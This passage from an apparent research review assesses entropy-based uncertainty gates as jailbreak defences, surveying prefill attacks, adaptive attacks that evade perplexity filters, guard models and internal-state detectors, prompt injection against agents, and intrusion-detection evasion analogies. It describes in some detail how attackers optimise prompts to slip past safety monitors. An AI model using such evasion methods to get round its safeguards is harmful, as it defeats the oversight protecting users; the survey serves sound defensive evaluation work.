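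Even a real rise in entropy might be too small to use as a trigger. When G. and Lindsey had chat models of about 70 billion parameters read answers written by other models, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats higher than on their own answers. Models of about 2 billion parameters showed almost no difference. In Shen and colleagues' data, scores within each group of answers had a standard deviation above 0.4 nats. The two studies used different models and texts, but a shift of 0.1 nats would be hard to detect amid variation of that size.

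A model that can notice a prefill will not necessarily show it in its entropy. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, recognised 9% to 35% of the prefills that opposed its preferences and never flagged its own text by mistake. In the Llama model they studied, G. and Lindsey traced this kind of explicit recognition to a mechanism separate from the one that links surprise to entropy. They suggest that a defence could be based on sensitivity to prefills. Such a defence might work better if it asked the model or read the relevant internal state instead of relying on token entropy.

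Anyone with an open-weight model could test this directly and fairly easily. They would record the entropy of each token the model generates after the prefill, keep only the continuations that a judge rates as harmful, and compare their entropy with that of the same model's ordinary answers. They would also need harmless prefilled answers as a control. If those had equally high entropy, the gate would be detecting the prefill rather than the harm.

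### Who can supply an opening

Prefilling requires control over the model's side of the conversation. Someone typing into an ordinary chat window doesn't normally have that control, but developers who use a model through its programming interface sometimes do. Anthropic's developer reference page *Create a Message* explains, as of November 2026, that if the last message in a request belongs to the assistant, the model continues from it. Models that don't support prefilling return an error, with a narrow exception. If one model refuses a request partway through its answer, the developer may pass the partial answer to another model to continue, even if that model doesn't otherwise allow prefilling. The text has to match what the first model wrote, so developers can't use the exception to supply an opening of their own.

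Support elsewhere is mixed. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accept prefilled text through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

This attack matters mainly for hosted services that use an uncertainty gate and accept prefilled answers, because anyone running a private copy of a model can leave out the gate. A provider can prevent the attack by rejecting prefilled answers, but developers would lose a feature they find useful.

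That would still leave prompts that lead the model to write a compliant opening itself. Qi and colleagues note that several automated attacks search for inputs that make an affirmative opening as probable as possible. The gate would then be applied to tokens the model chose, but the more successful the search, the lower the entropy of that choice.

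## Adaptive attacks on uncertainty estimates and perplexity filters

An attacker who knows about an uncertainty gate can search for inputs that keep its uncertainty score low. Researchers first ran such searches against image and email classifiers, where an attack slightly changes an input to make the model choose the wrong label. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. Models often seemed less certain about adversarial examples than about ordinary inputs, so flagging uncertain predictions looked like a promising defence.

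### A detector based on disagreement

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten published detectors and got past all of them. One of the ten measured uncertainty using *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. If the predictions change from run to run, the input is suspicious. With *F_r*(*x*) for the probabilities that one run assigns to the labels, and *L* for the number of runs, the score is

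$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} \lVert F_r(x) \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L} F_r(x) \Big\rVert^2,$$

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. The score is 0 if every run gives the same result. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs. If 29 of them put all their probability on one label and the last puts it all on another, the first term is 1, the second is about 0.94, and the score is 0.06. At a threshold of 0.02, that one disagreement triggers the detector. An attacker therefore needs an image that fools almost every random version of the network.

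On images of handwritten digits, this threshold caught 96% of the examples from two older attacks, with less than 1% false alarms. Carlini and Wagner then tried a stronger attack that ignored the detector, and the detector still caught 75% of the altered digits and 95% of the altered colour photographs. It also caught 60% of the examples from their first adaptive attack.

That attempt failed because it combined the classifier's output and the uncertainty score in a single objective, and the score varied so widely that the search made little progress. Carlini and Wagner then aimed to fool many random versions of the network at once, and 98% of their attacks succeeded. Anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that the detector stops most adaptive attacks.

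The detector did make attacks harder. Attackers had to change the digits about 80% more than without it, which is close to what a person would notice. They had to change the photographs about five times as much, although the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call this the only defence in their test that was "not completely broken". Keeping the network's weights secret helped little, though. Attacks prepared on one network fooled a second, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and slightly larger changes raised this to 98%.

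Semantic entropy also measures disagreement among repeated runs, so it may share some of this strength. Token entropy is less like the dropout detector because it is computed from the model's probabilities in a single run. Carlini and Wagner write that a network's reported confidence "can easily be controlled by an adversary".

### Wrong answers with high confidence and low uncertainty

Grosse and colleagues made low uncertainty an explicit condition of the attack. They studied Bayesian models, which average over many plausible versions of a classifier instead of relying on one. The average prediction gives the model's confidence, and the spread of the predictions gives its uncertainty. The attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* to an input *x* that satisfies two conditions:

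$$\min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{confidence}(f(x+\delta)) > 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{uncertainty}(f(x+\delta)) \le \mathrm{uncertainty}(f(x)).$$

The model is confident in the wrong label. Requiring the altered input to be no more uncertain than the original is stricter than requiring it to stay below a particular threshold, because any threshold that lets the original through also lets the altered input through.

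The uncertainty of a *Bayesian neural network* can jump when the input changes slightly, which makes this search difficult. Grosse and colleagues therefore attacked a *Gaussian process classifier*, a statistical model whose uncertainty changes more smoothly. They used five tasks with two classes each: one separated spam from ordinary email, two separated pairs of handwritten digits, and two separated pairs of clothing items. The attack succeeded on every input, although the confidence was often about 0.948, just below the target.

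Grosse and colleagues then showed the same altered inputs to Bayesian neural networks. These networks are usually more uncertain when they are wrong, and this was still true for a standard attack that the researchers ran for comparison. Under the new attack, the pattern reversed, and the networks were confident about many inputs they mislabelled and unsure about some they labelled correctly.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that different Bayesian models learn similar signs of confidence and uncertainty, so these measures cannot serve as a defence. That is a strong conclusion to draw from binary classification tasks and a substitute model trained on only 750 examples. The dropout detector at least forced attackers to make larger changes to their inputs. But the attack's success in transferring between models is troubling for any hosted service, because the attacker never needed access to the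 target model. Someone attacking a closed language model might similarly use an open-weight one as a substitute.

### Training against uncertainty attacks

Developers can make a classifier more robust by *adversarial training*, or training it on attacked inputs with the correct labels. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this also protects uncertainty estimates. The paper considers *over-confidence attacks*, which lower the estimated uncertainty so that the system accepts an input it should have sent for inspection. It also considers *under-confidence attacks*, which raise the estimated uncertainty and can overload the people or programs that do the inspecting. An uncertainty gate that calls a slow and expensive checker would be exposed to both.

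Attackers could still change the entropy of 23 image classifiers considerably after adversarial training. For each image, Ledda and colleagues measured the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce with changes of a limited size. On a ten-class task, where the maximum entropy is about 2.3 nats, the average difference ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats across models, excluding one model whose result they consider unreliable. On a 1,000-class task, where the maximum is about 6.9 nats, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 nats.

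In a test closer to evading a gate, Ledda and colleagues mixed photographs from familiar and unfamiliar classes and used entropy to tell them apart. Without an attack, the AUROC in six adversarially trained models was between 0.82 and 0.84. After an over-confidence attack on the unfamiliar photographs, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 in five models. In the sixth it fell to 0.35, so that model was usually more certain about the unfamiliar photographs than the familiar ones. Classifiers without adversarial training did even worse. In the group's earlier work, even small changes to the images could make such classifiers more certain about every unfamiliar image than about any familiar one.

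Adversarial training helps partly by making a model less confident in general. Ledda and colleagues show this for two classes. If the true probability of a label is *z* and an attack can shift the prediction by *β*, the best prediction under adversarial training is

$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1).$$

With *z* = 0.9 and *β* = 0.2, the model should predict 0.74 instead of 0.9, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats. An attacker then has to lower the entropy by more to get under a given threshold. However, the model is also less certain about ordinary inputs, so the designer may have to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, which reduces the added protection.

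All these results assume that the attacker can make only small changes, which is hard to defend for language models. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* points out that nobody looks over a prompt before the model reads it, so an attacker gains little by making the attack hard to see. They can rewrite the whole prompt, at any length the model can take in. The dropout detector helped mainly by forcing larger changes to the image, but forcing larger changes to a prompt would hardly hinder an attacker. *Baseline Defenses* suggests measuring the attacker's effort by computation rather than by the size of the change.

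### The perplexity filter

The perplexity filter is the closest precedent in language models. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that the designers of one such filter found perplexities above 1,000 in nearly 90% of the nonsense strings from a leading automated attack.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested a perplexity filter on five small chat models. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any prompt in a collection of plain harmful requests, so the filter passed those requests and flagged only what an attacker added. At most 1% of the attack prompts got through, and for most models none did.

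The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. The search now had to find text that both produced a jailbreak and had low perplexity, and the researchers varied the weight on each aim. As the weight on perplexity rose, the success rate soon fell below that of harmful requests with no attack. At a moderate weight, nearly all the prompts passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the version that scores short chunks of text. The best variant produced a jailbreak 52% of the time and passed the chunked filter 32% of the time. If these outcomes were independent, about 17% of attempts would do both.

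This result was a surprise because experience with images would have led researchers to expect a search to satisfy both aims quickly. The paper's explanation is that an image can change by tiny amounts in any direction, while a prompt can change only by whole tokens. The attack also already required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than a typical attack on an image classifier. The paper therefore describes the filter as successful even against an informed attacker, but qualifies this with the phrase "with currently available optimizers".

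False alarms were the bigger problem at the time. The basic filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions and the chunked one about 9%, with a high of 16% for one model. The paper calls rejecting that many harmless requests untenable and suggests passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead, which would make the filter an uncertainty gate on the prompt.

Later in 2023, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues reported in *AutoDAN* that their automatically generated attack text had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for ordinary prompts. They estimated that a filter would have to flag over 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

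The attack text's perplexity of 12 corresponds to an average surprise of about 2.5 nats per token, and the median of 126 for ordinary prompts corresponds to about 4.8. The attack text was more predictable than most of what people type, so no reasonable upper limit on perplexity could have caught it. A filter could also flag unusually low values, as the two-sided gate of Pu and colleagues does for attention entropy. But an attacker who can reach a perplexity of 12 can probably also reach 126.

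An adaptive attack failed, and a differently designed one soon succeeded against the same defence, much as had happened with the dropout detector. The qualification about current optimisers therefore mattered a great deal.

### Fluent attacks without a search

Attackers don't necessarily need an optimiser, because jailbreaks written by hand are usually fluent already. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources, and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Testing the perplexity filter at five thresholds gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks.

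The totals make the evidence look larger than it is. A perplexity filter scores the prompt, so the absence of alarms rests on 100 prompts rather than 3,000. If those prompts were a random sample, no alarms in 100 would imply a detection rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Prompts from the same online communities tend to resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is greater. The 346 jailbreaks average about 69 per threshold, and about nine in ten of them came from just two models. Two other models never complied in these runs, so their own safety training blocked the attacks.

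The average success rate was 13.3% without any defence and 11.5% in these runs. The perplexity score never triggered, so it can't explain the fall. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 records and may explain part of the fall, but some of it is probably chance. The success rate rose slightly on two models that had refused every prompt without a defence.

None of this was an adaptive attack, because Pratap and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in place, and they did not optimise any prompt against the filter. The filter's designers had also acknowledged that it fails on prompts written by people, and the audit measures the consequences of that limit on recent models. The fluent prompts had lower perplexity than the average for harmless text, so lowering the threshold would mostly flag ordinary users. Their perplexity was low simply because people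 had written them in normal sentences, so an attacker did not have to work to reduce it.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports a related finding about defences against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads for a user, such as an email. Google found that many defences that did well on its fixed tests failed against "small and subtle adaptations" of the attack, and it now runs adaptive attacks continuously against its models. The report doesn't conclude that imperfect defences should be abandoned, since they can still make attacks much more difficult and expensive.

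### Surprise at the prompt and uncertainty in the answer

The perplexity filter's poor record doesn't directly imply that a gate on the entropy of the answer would also do poorly. The filter scores how improbable someone else's text is under the model, while the gate scores how uncertain the model is about its own answer, and either score can be high when the other is low. A garbled question about the capital of France has high perplexity, but its answer is almost certain. A fluent request for a cat's name has low perplexity, but a model could answer it in hundreds of ways.

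An attacker also has much more control over the prompt than over the answer. They choose every token in the prompt and can estimate its perplexity on a private model before sending it. They can influence the answer only indirectly, unless the service accepts prefilled answers. One prompt can also produce several answers with different scores, so an attack on the gate has to work across that variation, just as an attack on the dropout detector had to work across random versions of the network.

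Hiding the token probabilities makes the attacker's task harder, but perhaps less than defenders might hope. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* notes that attackers who can't see a model's internal scores can often approximate them indirectly.

The most important difference is that an attacker can easily write a harmful request in prose fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter, but may find it harder to get a harmful answer that is both useful and low in entropy. An answer that repeats a stock phrase has very low entropy but is worthless to the attacker, while useful instructions may or may not be predictable enough to avoid triggering the safety mechanism. Past work on perplexity filters doesn't establish how often they would be.

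The filter failed because it relied on attacks containing nonsense strings, which were a feature of the automated attacks of the time but which jailbreaks turned out not to need. Carlini and Wagner similarly found that properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not. An entropy gate relies on models being uncertain when they comply with a harmful request. That uncertainty may be more fundamental than gibberish, because it plausibly comes from safety training rather than from one method of attack. But Vicuna's confident answers in the SENTRY tests show that it isn't universal.

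### Shifting a language model's confidence

Changes to a prompt can shift a language model's apparent confidence, but in the clearest recent results they make the model appear less confident, which would activate a safety mechanism that triggers on uncertainty.

In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) altered harmless questions using methods adapted from three families of jailbreak. They wanted to raise the models' uncertainty, because reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) tend to be overconfident. They sampled ten answers to each question and calculated the entropy over the final answers, so their measure is closer to semantic entropy than to token entropy.

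On average across four models, adding random characters raised the entropy by 11.8%, while the other two types of alteration raised it by 47.7% and 64.6%. One of the four was GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from 2026, where the two stronger alterations each raised entropy by roughly 60%. This result is one of the few pieces of evidence on recent commercial models.

Biéchy and colleagues explain the rise with a standard model of reinforcement learning, in which training rewards some lines of reasoning and penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The probability of a line of reasoning *t* for a question *x* is then

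$$\pi_\beta(t \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(t \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,t)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here *π*_ref is the model before this training, *R* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two lines of reasoning lead to different answers, were equally likely under *π*_ref and differ in reward by 1. With *β* = 0.25, the higher-reward one gets a probability of 0.98, and the entropy is 0.09 nats. With *β* = 1, it gets 0.73, and the entropy is 0.58 nats. Biéchy and colleagues propose that jailbreak-style changes act like an increase in *β*, moving the model back towards its earlier, less certain behaviour, though they describe their evidence as indirect.

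If they are right, the case for uncertainty gates is stronger, because jailbreaks would tend to raise uncertainty for a reason connected with training, much as Rubenbauer and colleagues supposed. But the entropy rose on harmless questions, which supports the possibility that the disguise in the SENTRY tests raised most models' scores whatever request it contained.

The exception was a set of easy mathematics problems, which the models solved about 95% of the time. On these, the alterations did not significantly reduce accuracy or make confidence less reliable. Biéchy and colleagues take this to mean that models largely stay certain where certainty is justified. A model might likewise stay certain when an attacker uses a jailbreak to request harmful information that it can reproduce accurately, but the study included no harmful requests.

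Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, optimised changes to prompts so that models would state lower confidence in their answers. They report that the attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers, and that most common defences helped little.

Someone evading a gate needs to raise the model's stated confidence, which isn't necessarily as easy as lowering it. A model that already claims to be 90% sure has little room to go up. The model also writes its stated confidence as part of its answer, and that number may not match its token probabilities. The finding is more relevant to the under-confidence attacks that Ledda and colleagues describe. If a gate relied on stated confidence, an attacker who could tamper with a service's instructions to the model might make the gate trigger on harmless questions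 until its operators raised the threshold or switched it off.

### Testing an entropy gate against an adaptive attack

None of these studies tests a gate on output entropy with an adaptive attack that also has to produce usable harmful content, though such a test may exist elsewhere. In the image and spam experiments, the classifiers only had to choose a wrong label. The perplexity filter scores the prompt rather than the output, and the work on confidence in language models uses harmless questions.

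Counting an attack as successful only if it produces usable content could change the result considerably. Suppose an attack keeps the score below the threshold in 80% of attempts, but a careful judge finds that only a tenth of those answers contain anything harmful and useful. The attacker's real success rate is then 8%, whereas a test that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases might report close to 80%.

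Carlini and Wagner's recommendations for testing detectors would apply here with little change. They ask researchers to use the strongest attacks available, give the attacker full knowledge of the defence and report detection at a fixed false alarm rate, preferably 1%. Researchers testing a gate should measure that rate on ordinary helpful answers. They should also attack the same model without the gate, to see how much protection the gate adds. If an informed attacker's success rate fell from 60% to 50%, the gate would have added little. A fall from 60% to 2% would be impressive, but researchers would need to try several differently designed attacks before concluding that the gate itself is that effective, because the dropout detector and the perplexity filter both looked strong against the first adaptive attack.

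## Adaptive attacks on other jailbreak detectors

Researchers have run many adaptive attacks on other language model defences, including detectors that, like an uncertainty gate, compare a single number with a threshold.

### Twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Three add protective instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model on examples of attacks, four are filters that classify text as safe or unsafe, and two rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. They tested two of the 12 against jailbreaks and the other ten against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads while working for someone else.

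Every attack repeated a cycle of proposing a text, seeing how the defended system responded, and revising the most promising attempts. One attack used the model's gradients, another used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, and a third had a language model rewrite earlier attempts in an evolutionary search. The fourth was an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

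The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The new success rates were 98% and 100% on the two jailbreak defences, and 96% on a retrained model with an originally reported rate of 2%. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to score highly without achieving the harmful aim.

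Of the 12, the four filters are the most similar to an uncertainty gate. The table shows results for an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email) built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack uses a standard template, and the adaptive attack uses the evolutionary search, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
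|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard held up best, at 71%, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. The filters raised the median number of queries the attacker needed from 13 to between 21 and 46. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort, especially for PIGuard. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously harmful, and Nasr and colleagues argue that the filters couldn't have flagged them without many more false alarms.

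### What the attacker can see

In the automated attacks on the filters, the attacker received each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.50, and three successive attempts score 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55. The attacker can tell from the scores that the changes are working, but with only the verdicts would see three identical refusals and have no reason to prefer the third attempt to the first. Nasr and colleagues note that a search with only pass-or-fail results is essentially random.

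*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) suggests how much a visible score can help an attacker. It tested attacks on 50 items that a guard model, which labels text as safe or unsafe, had flagged. The attacker's first attempt at each item, made before seeing any score, got past a hardened guard on 3 of the 50. Over three attacks that could use the score, the attacker got past it on 47. The main search was limited to 300 guard calls per item.

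An attacker can learn about an uncertainty gate's score from token probabilities, if the service returns them, or from visible effects such as a refusal. A graded intervention may reveal more than an on/off one, because its strength varies with the score. Sending the same prompt several times also gives the attacker some information, since a model that is certain of its wording tends to repeat it.

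A designer can hide the score from attackers, which probably helps a good deal. But *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack using only whether each input was blocked got past an Anthropic classifier after 660,000 queries and an OpenAI classifier after 800,000. The paper recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions. An ordinary account would probably be banned long before it made that many queries. These counts are only loosely comparable with the few dozen queries in the table, because the classifiers were much stronger systems than the four filters.

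People can also succeed without a score. The contestants in Nasr and colleagues' study could see the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know whether a defence was in place. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The contestants had the advantage of numbers, with up to about 500 people working on a scenario. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

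### How many tries

An adaptive attacker usually gets more tries than a fixed attack, and this alone raises the success rate. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested recent models as agents in 21 scenarios. Attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first attempt. Within 15 rounds, in which they could see earlier responses and change their approach, they succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time.

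Part of the increase may come from repeated tries rather than adaptation. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent tries, even if the attacker learns nothing. A fair test of adaptation would therefore give a non-adaptive attacker the same number of tries. The distinction may not matter much to a designer, since a real attacker can both retry and learn.

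These studies allow more attempts than a person would be likely to type, but a script could make them easily. *AttriGuard* (2026), which evaluates defences for agents, allows 200 evaluations per case and warns that testing against a fixed collection of attacks can substantially overestimate robustness. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 queries, but their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. They deliberately assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, arguing that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of commodity processors can break it in a day. That standard is reasonable for protecting against the most dangerous uses of a model, but less useful for estimating how often an ordinary user would get past a filter.

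### Detectors that read the model's internal state

The filters in Nasr and colleagues' study take text as input, but entropy comes from the model's own computations, so detectors that use other internal signals may be a better comparison. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, ran adaptive attacks on four such detectors and on their own, MTK. None of the five uses token entropy or perplexity. The paper mentions a perplexity detector among earlier work but doesn't attack it.

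The attacker had full access to the model and the detector, and searched for a text *S* that minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{jailbreak}}(S) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{evasion}}(S).$$

The first term is low when the model is likely to comply, and the second is low when the detector is unlikely to flag the prompt. The weight *λ* sets the balance between them. For an entropy gate, the second term could be the entropy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a calibration set of harmless prompts.

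| Detector | What it examines | Standard attack detected, Llama 2 | Adaptive attack detected, Llama 2 | Adaptive attack detected, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Resemblance of the internal state to a refusal | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | Whether the internal state lies in a region learned as safe | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | Last layer, using a small classifier | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | The model's gradients | 71% | 12% | 0% |
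| MTK | Changes from layer to layer | 95% | 76% | 85% |

All four older detectors failed almost completely on Vicuna, and three of them did nearly as badly on Llama 2. The attacks still worked as jailbreaks in 57% to 81% of cases on Llama 2 and 81% to 92% on Vicuna.

MTK did much better. It stores the model's internal states for 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it ranks these states by their distance from the new prompt's state and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt should stay close to other harmless prompts at every layer, while a jailbreak tends to look malicious at some layers and harmless at others. A standard anomaly detector then flags unusual sequences of ranks.

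Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate how often an attack both works and escapes detection by multiplying its success rate by the share of attacks the detector misses. For MTK, this gives 17% on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna, compared with averages of 60% and 88% for the other four. Multiplying is correct only if success and detection are independent. If the attacks that escaped were also the ones that worked, MTK's figure on Llama 2 could be as high as 24%, still far better than the rest.

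It is less clear how MTK would fare against an attack that doesn't rely on gradients. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't follow their gradient, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used three smoother quantities as stand-ins. At one setting, one of these cut detection to 29%, but only 21% of the attacks then worked as jailbreaks. They didn't try anything like the evolutionary search in Nasr and colleagues' study, which needs no gradients, and they acknowledge that stronger attacks might defeat MTK. The dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner attacked also caught most of the examples from their first adaptive attempt.

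A simple entropy gate wouldn't share MTK's advantage, because next-token entropy is a smooth function of the model's probabilities and an attacker with the weights can follow its gradient. The four detectors that failed had the same weakness.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences, using agents that browse websites for a user. The attacker shows the agent a pop-up that looks ordinary but leads to a harmful action, such as downloading a malicious file. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, but not its weights, and can use the defence's feedback to revise the page over up to 10 rounds. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times so that a single lucky run couldn't decide the result.

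The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that see only screenshots and against agents that also receive a list of the page's interactive elements. Most of the defences hardly worked against the fixed pages either. Averaging the published rates gives a success rate for fixed attacks of about 78% against the screenshot-only agents and 81% against the others.

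The few defences that initially worked are the informative cases. SnapGuard, which examines screenshots, cut the success rate of fixed attacks on the second type of agent from 89.3% to 15.9%, but adaptive attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the page's visual complexity, which has little to do with whether the page is malicious. DeAction, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's task, let through 70.4% of fixed attacks and 74.1% of adaptive ones on the same type of agent. Its protection was weak but barely changed under adaptation, perhaps because it examines the action the attacker needs instead of an incidental feature of the page. This explanation is at best partial, because on the screenshot-only agent the success rate rose from 60.9% for fixed attacks to 88.3% for adaptive ones.

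Switching to a different fixed attack weakened one detector, WARD-2B, far more than adapting the attack did. The detector stopped every attack that had succeeded without it in an older collection, where the pop-ups state their malicious purpose openly. On the new fixed pages, attacks succeeded 87.0% to 91.5% of the time. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues then retrained the detector on their own pages. This lowered the success rate of those attacks to 0%, but raised the rate of false alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9% on one type of agent and 76.7% on the other.

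### How much this says about uncertainty gates

None of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study of 12 defences or in the two later tests was a gate on output entropy. The results therefore apply to uncertainty gates only by analogy, and the analogy is closer in some respects than in others.

An uncertainty gate resembles these detectors mainly because it also reduces a neural network's computations to one number and compares it with a threshold. Much the same search evaded filters with different designs and training data, so the attacks didn't depend on a flaw peculiar to one detector. SnapGuard's visual check is an especially close parallel because, like entropy, it measures something other than harm.

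The reinforcement-learning attack might evade a gate as a by-product. Against the two jailbreak defences, the attacker's score combined a safety classifier's rating with the perplexity of a harmful target text under the defended model. Lowering that perplexity makes the model more confident in the harmful text. If the model gives a target token a probability of 0.98, the entropy at that step is between about 0.10 and 0.33 nats for a vocabulary of 100,000. Even the upper figure is below the average entropy of refusals in all four models that Shen and colleagues measured. Such an attack could therefore avoid triggering a gate while the model writes the target text, even if the attacker did not know about the gate. The model may be less certain in the rest of its answer, and a gate that continues to measure could still be triggered there.

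These results may not carry over to an output gate, which scores the model's answer. The four filters, like perplexity filters, score text that the attacker writes. Success in a prompt-injection test can also mean a single unwanted email, so the harmful output may be short and follow a set format. A jailbreak that has to produce pages of accurate instructions gives a gate many more chances to trigger. Jailbreaks can also succeed, as the 98% and 100% attack success rates against the two jailbreak defences show, but neither defence monitored uncertainty.

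The attackers' large query budgets weaken the analogy less than their access to scores does. Most successful searches needed far fewer queries than the limit, but a service can hide its scores.

An entropy gate would probably not hold up much better than these detectors against an attacker who could see its score. The 90% figure doesn't carry over to an entropy gate, because the attacker would also have to find harmful answers that are both useful and predictable. SENTRY's detection rates and the 97% of attacks that Dang and colleagues report blocking with TERM on one model are weak evidence about an attacker who adapts, because they come from tests against fixed attacks. So did many of the near-zero attack success rates originally reported for the 12 defences.

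Nasr and colleagues consider detectors a limited but useful part of a broader defence, because they are fairly easy to deploy and can still block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". Their results support this for only some detectors. PIGuard cut the success rate of the fixed template on Gemini from 30% to 0%, and Protect AI halved it, but PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly changed it. PIGuard and Protect AI also interfered most with ordinary work, so an uncertainty gate that stopped as many copied attacks with fewer false alarms would improve on both.

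## Experience from intrusion detection

Computer security has a much longer history of safeguards triggered by unusual activity. An *intrusion detection system* monitors a computer or network for break-ins. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes two main strategies. *Signature detection* looks for patterns listed in advance as signs of an attack. *Anomaly detection* learns what activity is normal and flags departures from it.

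Anomaly detection is attractive because it doesn't depend on a list of known attacks, which is always out of date. Axelsson reports that in tests of several signature-based systems by the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. Rubenbauer and colleagues similarly argue for SENTRY because it needs no knowledge of particular attacks. A gate whose threshold is set from harmless prompts is in effect an anomaly detector that represents normal activity by a single number.

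### Monitors that misread what they watch

Network monitors of the 1990s mostly worked by reading copies of passing packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and predicting how the receiving machine would handle them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, pointed out that a monitor often lacks the information to predict this, because two machines may handle the same unusual packet differently. An attacker can therefore send traffic that looks harmless to the monitor but works as an attack on the target.

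Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular commercial products and concluded that a skilled attacker could completely evade all four. One was a general monitoring tool rather than a finished intrusion detector, and they could run only some of their tests on another. All four relied on signatures, so the tests don't show whether detectors that learn what is normal can be evaded. The result applies to any safeguard that examines something other than what it protects.

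A gate avoids this problem if it computes entropy from the model's own probabilities while the model writes the answer. SENTRY doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because it always takes the most probable token, while a service that draws tokens at random may send the user a different opening. The problem would be worse if a developer saved computation by measuring uncertainty on a smaller stand-in model.

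Ptacek and Newsham also describe passive monitors as "fail-open", meaning that traffic keeps flowing unprotected if the monitor stops working. An uncertainty gate has a similar property even when it works perfectly, because the answer goes out unless the gate triggers. An attacker who keeps the gate from triggering can therefore get an answer out without it being checked for safety.

Some of the products could automatically block the apparent source of an attack. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker could forge attacks from important addresses to make the system cut off its own users. Attackers could similarly abuse a gate that suspends accounts if they can plant text in documents that other people ask the model to read.

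### Attacks that imitate normal activity

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied a detector called pH, which watches programs instead of network traffic. It records a program's *system calls*, which are requests for the operating system to do something, such as open a file. In training, pH learns which short sequences of calls normally occur. Afterwards, it counts unfamiliar sequences and slows the program down, doubling the delay with each one.

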